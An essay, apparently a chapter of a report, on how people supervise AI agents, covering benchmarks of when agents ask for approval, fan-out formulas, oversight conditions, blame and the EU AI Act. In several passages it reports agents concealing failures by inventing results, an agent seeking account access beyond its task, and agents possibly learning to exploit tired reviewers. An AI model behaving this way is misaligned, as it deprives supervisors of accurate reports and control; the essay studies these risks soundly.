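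The share she catches also has to stay the same, and it probably won't. If approval fatigue sets in, each question not only interrupts her but also makes the next one less useful. The share also varies widely between emails, which a single average doesn't show. She would recognise the steel supplier's name at once, but might well approve an email with the wrong amount in it.

Finally, somebody has to choose *G* and *L*. The officer may see an unwanted email as an embarrassment, while the purchasing manager may worry that it could create a contract. If the manager puts the loss at 990, the agent has to be 99% sure before it sends anything without asking. The agent's developer, who wants it to finish jobs without fuss, may prefer a lower loss figure than either of them. Calculation can't settle a disagreement about whose interests count and by how much, so someone with the authority to decide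 has to choose the values.

The calculation also treats a question only as a way to learn what the person wants. But a firm may require a manager to approve every large payment, even when everyone knows she will say yes, because she is accountable for it. Such a rule should override the calculation.

### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers have usually described the division of control as a scale. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the best-known version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a job into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

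Their scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and tells her afterward: always at level 7, only if she asks at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores her.

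On this scale, an agent can be highly automated in one part of a job and not in another. The officer could leave the matching entirely to the agent (level 7 or higher) and keep the emails at level 5. But each level number combines several aspects of control. If she doesn't respond, the agent does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much she finds out about what the agent has done.

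Critics' more basic objection is that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable. When a designer moves "select an action" from the person to the machine, the person has to check the machine's selection, which is a different task and sometimes a harder one. The critics say the designer imagines that the rest of the job stays the same. They also call the scales unscientific, of little use, and suited only to a fixed division of work.

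Kaber and Endsley both replied in 2018 in defence of levels of automation. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers measure how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, and can change from moment to moment. Designers must also decide how much to automate, whether or not they use a scale.

This is a good answer to the criticisms that the scales are useless and that they are fixed. It answers the criticism about interchangeable parts less directly, because a scale shows that the machine now selects the action but not that the person now has the new job of checking. Kaber and Endsley could fairly reply that their experiments are meant to find such side effects, and that researchers need levels to compare before they can find any.

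Researchers call automation adaptive if the system sets the level of automation and adaptable if the person does. A review by Calhoun (2021), which the National Academies cite, found that adaptable automation generally led to lower workload and better performance, and that people preferred it, though there were few studies. But a busy person may never get round to changing the level. The officer, for example, would have to stop writing her report to do it.

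### Designing for interdependence

Designers can instead start from interdependence, meaning how each party's work depends on the other's. They first ask what the person and the machine each need to see, predict and direct in the other, then use the answers to decide how much the machine should do alone.

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested what happens when designers neglect this. Twenty-four students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, or any block outside the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

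Each student played with the agent at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, they ordered every step, such as entering a room. At the second, one command covered several steps. At the third, they could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a particular colour. At the highest, they told it once to achieve the goal, and it chose which blocks to fetch.

As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to manage but harder to follow and predict. At the highest level, the two players often carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the agent blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at this level. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the third level and 17% chose the highest.

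The teams were fastest at the third level on average, but the differences in time could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but we would expect 75% if all four levels were equally fast. The experiment supports the claim that a silent, independent partner causes collisions, but gives little support to the claim that the team takes longer.

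The study also can't separate the effects of the agent's autonomy from those of its silence, because the researchers deliberately left out any other communication. If the agent had announced which colour it was fetching, it would presumably have avoided most of the duplicated work. The researchers conclude roughly the same, recommending that agents be designed for coordination from the start, rather than made less capable.

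The officer depends on her agent less than the students did, because she isn't matching invoices alongside it. But the agent and the purchasing manager are both dealing with the steel supplier, and neither can see what the other is doing. A shared note that the contract is under negotiation might fix that, but giving the agent more or less autonomy would not.

### Do agents know when to ask?

The calculation is useful only if agents can tell which actions they should ask about first. HiL-Bench, described earlier, found that models often failed to notice missing information. An agent can also have all the information it needs and still lack permission to act.

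*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two, using 156 short scenarios that each contain an instruction and a proposed action. The model can go ahead, ask the user for approval, ask for missing information, or decline. Most scenarios are paired with another that differs in one respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

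The ten models, which included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's instruction no longer covered the action. They chose to act 17 to 63 points less often when the action was made irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models, which is a concern for people whose agents send email.

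Every model also asked for the user's approval less often when it had to do the work itself than when it judged a proposed action. A second test presented 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking for approval fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do may therefore greatly overestimate how careful it is. But the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, the model chose its own action, so it may sometimes have picked a safer one that needed no approval.

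The right answers aren't obvious, either. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. In eight of the twelve cases where the user had asked for something narrower, at least two of the students would still have let the agent act. The models treated the limits of an instruction more strictly than the students did.

The three models Pochampally tested followed an explicit rule 97% to 100% of the time when the scenario included one, which is the most useful result for a supervisor. If the officer had thought to write "Never send an email until I have approved it," the rule would probably have worked.

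Asking also has to lead to better work. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents that could consult a person as an equal partner, on 397 tasks such as rebooking flights and writing code. Averaged over five models, the partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4.1 went from 13% to 67% on research tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, gained nothing overall. On the same research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 consulted its partner very little, handed in a proposal 87% of the time and never met the standard.

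More human involvement did not always help. When the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1 solved 27 tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved there. The models are old by current standards, and language models also played the people. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the person held information the agent lacked, which guaranteed that a good question could uncover something useful. A simulated partner doesn't get tired of answering, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a person tires and starts to catch a smaller share of errors.

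In Collaborative Gym, a test by Yijia Shao and colleagues, a person and an agent share a workspace and either can act at any time. Communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the errors spoiled the result.

An agent that rarely consults anyone may still be dividing the work sensibly. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents and people shared a maze, each with a marker to move towards the same exit. On every turn, the agent either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. Three of the four models could solve the maze alone almost every time. On the first turn, these three nearly always moved their own marker when its route was no longer than the person's, and gave the move to the person 78% to 83% of the time when the person's route was shorter. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of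 mazes alone, and whether it gave the move to the person depended little on who was closer to the exit.

So how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it asks. The sample was tiny, with four of the paper's authors as the human players. The agents also knew exactly where both markers stood in the maze, so they could work out when the person had the advantage. The officer's agent had no such information. Her advantage was that she remembered a letter and had heard about a negotiation, and nothing in the accounts pointed to either.

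### What users do with experience

Programmers who use agents a lot tend to hand over the initiative and step in when they see a need. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

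Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it. On this interpretation, experienced users let the agent take the initiative but keep their authority over it.

That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users eventually changing that setting. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and may have trusted it more from the start. An interruption is also not always a correction, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

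On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval before acting. Most of its questions were therefore about what the user wanted or knew. Users can answer such questions without having watched the work, but they have to be watching to interrupt at the right moment. Even experienced users let the agent continue without interruption in more than 90% of turns.

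## One person supervising several agents

People who rarely interrupt an agent have time to start another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers from Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. They typically started another agent because they were waiting for one to finish. The researchers sought people with plenty of experience running more than two, so three is probably high for ordinary users. One developer who ran five or six was nearly always answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "doing full-time coding again".

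### Neglect time and fan-out

Long before language-model agents existed, robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person can manage. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend with it to get it working well again. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working this way.

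Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of its supervisor's time. It takes up four minutes in every 24, or a sixth of her time, so she can manage six. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While she spends four minutes with each of the other five agents, the sixth uses up its 20 minutes. The "+ 1" stands for the agent she is dealing with, which the formula counts as working. That is right for a robot that keeps moving while someone steers it, but if an agent pauses while she reads, only five of the six are working at any moment.

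Olsen and Goodrich divide each visit into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. This seems even more likely with language-model agents, because typing an instruction is easy but there is far more to read. Long and colleagues cite research in which programming agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads.

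### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 moving. The average was 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that could plan a route around nearby ones. In mazes with fewer obstacles, it was 9.1 for the planning robots.

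Olsen and Wood could not time the thinking that went into each visit, so they calculated the effort per visit by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. They then checked whether the result was the same for all three kinds of robot, which had the same controls. It was the same in both sets of mazes, which supports the formula indirectly, but it differed when a smaller display forced people to scroll. In another race, speeding up the bouncing robots reduced fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, and the calculated effort per visit fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Visits apparently take more effort when there are more robots to keep track of, so a supervisor who times her visits to one agent will overestimate how many she can manage.

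Neglect time was also hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first timed how long robots could run without a person, but these estimates were much too high, because in the races people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short, safe goals to robots they didn't trust.

### Agents that wait

The formula assumes that the supervisor attends to each agent as soon as it needs her. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds two delays. An agent may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her, which is a loss of situation awareness.

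fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

If each agent in the example spends three minutes in the queue and goes unnoticed for another three, fan-out falls from six to three (20/(4 + 3 + 3) + 1). It also falls to three if she notices at once but needs three extra minutes to remember what the agent was doing, although those minutes count as interaction time.

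Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated military aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise fell by up to 67% when the calculation included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator, mostly because operators lost situation awareness. It still fell by 36% when the aircraft were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions. The experiment always used four aircraft, so it didn't test how many the operators could actually manage.

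Queueing time also depends on the number of agents, so a figure measured with one team size won't hold for another. In a standard queueing model, where neglect times vary randomly around 20 minutes and interaction times around four, each of six agents would wait nearly six minutes each time it needed the supervisor. With three agents, the wait would be about a minute and a half. With six agents and no delays, the supervisor would be busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit the supervisor to four agents.

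### Agents that carry on in error

The simplest robots in the races stopped when they hit an obstacle, but a language-model agent that has gone wrong may keep working at full speed. The finance officer's agent was matching invoices and sending emails all afternoon, so by the original definition she could have neglected it for that long. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a version of this problem, in which a robot gets steadily closer to its target while heading into a dead end.

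Idle time matters less in an office, where an agent waiting for an answer usually finishes later. So it makes sense to base an office agent's neglect time on the harm an unnoticed error could do before the supervisor next checks on it.

Suppose an agent goes wrong at random, on average once every *M* minutes, and each further minute of work then causes harm equivalent to *d* minutes of the supervisor's time. A visit takes *v* minutes and always finds the error. If she leaves the agent for *t* minutes between visits, an error lasts *t*/2 minutes on average. Per minute of the agent's work, she spends about *v*/*t* minutes on visits and loses about *dt*/(2*M*) to errors. The total is lowest when

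*t* = √(2*vM*/*d*)

If a visit takes four minutes, an agent makes one error every 200 minutes, and each minute in error does one minute of harm (all invented figures), the supervisor should visit each agent every 40 minutes. The original formula then gives a fan-out of 11 agents. If the agents can send emails and each minute in error does 16 times as much harm, she should visit each one every ten minutes and can manage only three. Restricting agents to drafts can therefore greatly raise fan-out without making them more capable.

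Her visits may not find every error. If each visit has a 40% chance of catching an error, the best interval in the 40-minute case falls to about 20 minutes, and fan-out falls from 11 to 6. Even these figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of catching the error, which isn't true for someone who accepts "bank charges" as the explanation every time.

The formula assumes that agents are independent, but they may depend on one another. If the officer had a second agent forecasting next quarter's costs from the matched invoices, it would use the packaging supplier's old prices. Its arithmetic could be perfect, so the officer would find nothing wrong by checking that agent alone.

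### Supervising through a coordinating agent

A supervisor with too many agents to check individually can have another agent report on them. Du and colleagues built three interfaces to Relic, their group of software agents. In the first, the person joined the group as an ordinary member and had to make sense of its tasks, reviews and rules. The second added a secretary agent to help with delegated work, but still showed the person the rest of the group's activity. In the third, the person deals mainly with the secretary, which summarises the work, passes on decisions that need human judgement, and shows the underlying evidence when asked. It also turns the person's remarks into tasks, constraints or proposed rules.

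In the test described earlier, four team members found this version easier to follow, though their own deliberation remained the bottleneck. None of the four had helped design Relic or its interfaces. Sometimes an agent with enough authority settled a question before the tester had answered it.

The testers could prevent this by pausing the whole group. But if the group pauses for every important decision, it can work only as fast as the person decides, which removes much of the benefit of autonomous agents. Du and colleagues suggest holding back only irreversible actions, slowing part of the work, or setting a deadline after which another authorised member may decide. But people probably take longest over the hardest decisions, so a deadline would pass those decisions to an agent. The paper gives the testers' impressions without timings or error counts, so we don't know how much time the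 secretary saved or whether its summaries left out anything important.

The coordinating agent also has to supervise the others, and may do it badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes how an agent that divides a long programming task among several others may fail to monitor them, leave failed work unrepaired, or plan to collect their results too late to meet the deadline. A person who relies on the coordinating agent's summary won't learn about failures that the agent missed.

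### A shared feed

Agents can also report directly to the person. In *Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), five agents post their work to a shared feed like a social network's. Four of them provide statistics, charts, background research and summaries. The fifth looks for unexplored patterns and, without being asked, posts about them. People steer the analysis by replying to posts or liking them, and can see which posts support or contradict one another.

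Twenty-four people each spent 30 minutes exploring data with Treadstone and 30 minutes with ChatGPT. They rated Treadstone higher for exploring diverse ideas (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.3) and for organising results (4.2 to 3.5). Eighteen thought it supported exploration better, while 15 found ChatGPT easier to use. Several described moving from doing the analysis to supervising it. Some liked that agents posted without being asked, but one said that when several posted at once, "the sheer volume of information was overwhelming".

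The study did not measure whether people reached correct conclusions or noticed the agents' mistakes. It also compared a system that had five agents and a feed with a single chatbot, so its results don't show which of these differences people liked. Lee and colleagues worry that such easy steering could encourage overreliance, and suggest making it harder to accept a conclusion than to choose a direction.

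A feed lets people see disagreements that a secretary might smooth over, but agreement in the feed may be weak evidence. All five agents ran on the same model, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that early posts can influence what the agents write later. If one agent attributed the short payments to bank charges and three others repeated the explanation, the four posts would give the officer hardly more evidence than the first alone.

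### What each response hides

A supervisor can reduce how much she has to read by using a coordinating agent, having the system pass on only selected decisions, or running fewer agents. Each option leaves her unaware of different things.

| Response | What it may hide |
|---|---|
| Summaries by a coordinating agent | Disagreements between agents, and failures the coordinator missed |
| Escalation of selected decisions | Errors that no agent recognised, and small decisions that matter only in combination |
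| A limit on the number of agents | Further agents that one of the permitted agents has started |

Du and colleagues propose that agents handle routine, reversible matters themselves, periodically summarise recurring ones, and refer a decision to a person when it is irreversible, unresolved or has a large impact. This fits the previous section's rule for when to act and when to ask, and under it the officer would probably have seen the email to the steel supplier. But each of the four short payments was small, reversible and, as far as the agent could tell, settled. The officer would see the price rise only if something grouped the payments by supplier.

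A poor rule for choosing what needs attention can be worse than checking every agent in turn. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. If the system directs people to whichever robot is making the least progress, it will keep sending them back to that one, even though they should abandon it. Similarly, the system could keep sending the officer to an agent stuck on a trivial task while another agent quickly makes expensive mistakes. She may also take longer to understand a problem if she doesn't know why the system chose it.

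Limiting the number of agents a person supervises doesn't filter out any information, but it's easy to set the limit too high. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning tool, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With these tools, the developers completed 63% more short programming tasks in a given time, and the peak number of agents they supervised at once rose by one. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents, though a study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement. A firm that based its limit on how many agents people could keep busy would have raised it by one, with no evidence that they could correct the extra agent's work.

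The limit should instead depend on how much work the supervisor can check. This would also cover agents that start other agents, because the work of ten sub-agents needs checking even if the officer has only one window open. If she falls behind, she can hold off on new work until she has read the finished drafts. The limit also makes summaries safer, because she has time to open the evidence behind them.

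## What it takes for human authority to be real

A supervisor with more agents than she can check still has the final say over all of them. Suppose the finance officer's firm has a rule that she alone decides what its suppliers receive. Nobody disputes her authority, and the agent would stop if she told it to. But she doesn't know it is sending emails, so she never tells it to stop.

### Four conditions

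Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. We can see what each contributes by taking it away from the officer and leaving her the other three.

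Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Without it, the officer might read the list of emails, remember the negotiation with the steel supplier and press "pause", but the mail server would still send the complaint because the agent had already queued it. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option. A button that stopped every payment the firm makes would give her causal power, even though she would hate to press it.

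Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. As with the cognitive gap, this doesn't require knowing everything. The officer lacks epistemic access in the case of the packaging supplier. She can reopen its four invoices at any time, but she doesn't know that the agent missed a price rise.

Someone with self-control can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. Suppose the officer has been approving requests since eight in the morning and clicks "yes" on the steel supplier's email without taking in the name. The button worked and the name was on the screen, but she was no longer really deciding. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where the fault lies more in the job than in the person because the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

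Finally, she has to want to reduce the risk. If her bonus depended on clearing every invoice by the end of the quarter, she might see the danger in the email and ignore it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who has to correct unfairness in a hiring tool while inviting only the candidates who look best. Designers can't prevent such conflicts, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges, though more satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

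Philosophers commonly require the first three conditions before they hold someone morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

One difficulty is that "enough" is vague. Whenever a supervisor fails, we can say afterwards that she didn't know enough, and critics found the same circularity in situation awareness. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness, arguing that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. But a firm can avoid the circularity by deciding in advance what its supervisor has to notice and do, then planting an error to see whether she does it.

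A person's sense of control is a poor measure of her actual control. The people who tried TaskVM felt more in control but did not intervene more successfully. Still, at least some people notice when they lack power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to control. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 153 frequent chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 but their control at only 3.3.

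### Blame without control

A person who lacks these conditions may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what the technology did.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of how much was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. But a filter had been clogging for weeks, and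 the managers had kept the plant running. The operators had the power to change what happened and used it badly, largely because their instruments were misleading.

The crash of Air France 447 shows how rules can concentrate blame on the pilot. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on this model and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish also points out that American regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can then be found at fault. Companies that offer AI chat services do something similar when they warn users that the system makes mistakes and tell them to check its answers.

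Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Elish chose these cases and relies heavily on American press coverage, so they show how misplaced blame arises but not how common it is. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and a careless supervisor could use the idea of misplaced blame as an excuse. The four conditions help to distinguish misplaced blame from deserved blame. If the firm allowed the agent to send email and didn't tell the officer, most of the blame for the first six emails belongs to whoever did that. If she turned the permission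 on herself to save time, much of the blame is hers.

### Better supervisors, automated checks or proof

Researchers and companies disagree about what to do when a supervisor can't use her authority. Mitchell and colleagues want to strengthen the supervisor. An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can test every sequence in advance, and the finished result may not show what went wrong along the way. Someone therefore has to judge the work while it is happening. If supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to do it, a better display won't be enough, because a tired or unpractised supervisor gets little from a good explanation. Developers should treat the supervisor's mental limits as seriously as the agent's abilities, and employers should organise her work to keep her alert and skilled. Mitchell and colleagues also don't expect better-aligned agents to make supervision unnecessary,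 because an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them.

Anthropic starts from how people handle permission requests. In Claude Code, these requests gave programmers dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about commands. For many people, then, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. The automated check that replaced the requests in August 2026 blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. In one case inside the company, an agent that needed only to read billing data tried to get full control of the account, and the check caught the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Handing over routine approvals could increase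 a person's authority, because she would have attention left for the decisions that need her. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, so the choice between human and automated approval now affects office work too.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty tool acceptable even if people can't catch its errors. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on tools such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. The documents often cite human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and most of the research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Washington State, for instance, allows its agencies some uses of facial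 recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". If the reviewers miss its errors, the public is left with a faulty tool and a false sense of security, and a junior official takes the blame. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

These positions are partly compatible. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They disagree mostly about whether to rely on a person or a machine when either could do the checking.

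For plainly dangerous commands, the evidence favours the automated check over human reviewers. The check caught 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test, and adding every refusal by the human testers would have raised that to just under 90%. But anyone could recognise those commands as dangerous without knowing the user's business. Marking four short payments as matched isn't destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, so there is no reason for the check to block it. The email to the steel supplier does go outside those systems, but the officer's own words seemed to allow it.

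Green's demand for evidence applies to automated checks as much as to people. The main difficulty is that the evidence can go out of date, since a developer may replace the agent a month after an agency tests its reviewers. Tests of how well people find certain kinds of error would probably stay valid longer than tests of how often one agent makes those errors.

### When people have the final say

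The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision.

The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* mistakenly reports that they did worse than "either alone".

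The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The combination also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, though the gain for creative tasks could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no measurable difference.

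Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. They describe an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Having the final say helped only people who knew when to overrule the AI. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to believe would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

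The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because an employer has to choose between them before knowing which will do better. Picking the winner afterwards also slightly overstates its performance, since it may have been lucky in that experiment. Most of the experiments also tested older systems that gave a single piece of advice, which is very different from an agent taking several hundred steps.

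Newer systems have not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors. The analysis also isn't specifically about agents, and it leaves out work that hasn't been peer reviewed.

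Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation. The earlier analysis also suggested it, but only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to divide the work. The machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person picks from them. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate.

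Some evidence about agents themselves is encouraging. In Collaborative Gym, the shared workspace mentioned earlier, working together improved performance for both real and simulated users. HAS-Bench also found gains, but its simulated people held information that the agent needed. In both, the person was a partner in the work, whereas the officer was writing a report.

So the officer's final say is probably most useful on questions about suppliers, where she knows things the agent doesn't. She would add much less by checking its arithmetic or approving its commands. If her attention is limited, it should go to the seventeen emails and the rule about bank charges.

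*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that a human should be in charge so that somebody is accountable, even though machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. Accountability is a good reason to give a person authority only if she has real control. Otherwise, making her accountable creates the crumple zone that Elish describes.

### What an employer can change

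Mitchell and colleagues propose many organisational measures, which they did not test. Four of these measures directly concern whether a supervisor can use her authority.

The best-supported measure is regular practice without AI. In the studies of older automation described earlier, it helped people keep their skills. Airlines train pilots in simulators with deliberate faults, so that they practise diagnosing problems as well as flying. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at finding those errors later, but add that the benefits of training have been inconsistent. The officer could match 40 randomly chosen invoices by hand each quarter. There would be about a one-in-three chance that the sample included one of the packaging supplier's short payments, and she would see it without the agent's explanation.

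Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It may help, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but the experiment didn't test rotation. One drawback is that a new supervisor doesn't know the state of the work. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for that reason, so it would make sense to change supervisors between batches of invoices rather than partway through one.

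An employer can also have the work checked by someone who doesn't gain from approving it. The officer needs finished accounts for her report, so she has a reason to accept them. Accountants apply this principle when they have one person enter a payment and another approve it. But a colleague with no stake in the report may never have seen the supplier's letter. The officer could write down what she expects to find, and the colleague could decide whether the agent's work matches.

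The last measure is to remove targets that discourage scrutiny, such as invoices cleared per hour. Reporting requirements can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report whenever she overrules the system may stop overruling it. A firm could avoid this by asking for short explanations of a random sample of decisions, including approvals. Mitchell and colleagues offer sensible reasons for rotation, separation and better targets, but a firm that adopts these measures should check whether its supervisors catch more errors as a result.

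### Careless approvals as training data

A supervisor's approval may also affect people she never meets. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that developers who train agents on approvals will produce agents that are good at getting tired people to approve things.

The problem is worse if the agent conceals its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents did this by inventing results or files. If an agent could also predict what its supervisor was unlikely to open, it could choose plans, explanations or timing that hid a problem from her. She would keep approving its work, and her approvals would count in its favour.

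They suggest looking for such a loop by tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident and easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. A correlation wouldn't prove that the loop exists, because a long task could both tire the supervisor and lead to a brief summary. A stronger test would train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones, and compare how often each hid its mistakes. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with AI feedback. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss of human correction, but the change would also reduce the influence of careless approvals.

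### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

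- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk systems include systems that screen job applicants or judge a person's creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as lifts. An agent that ranked applicants for a job in a finance department would count as high-risk, but one that matched supplier invoices in the same department probably would not.

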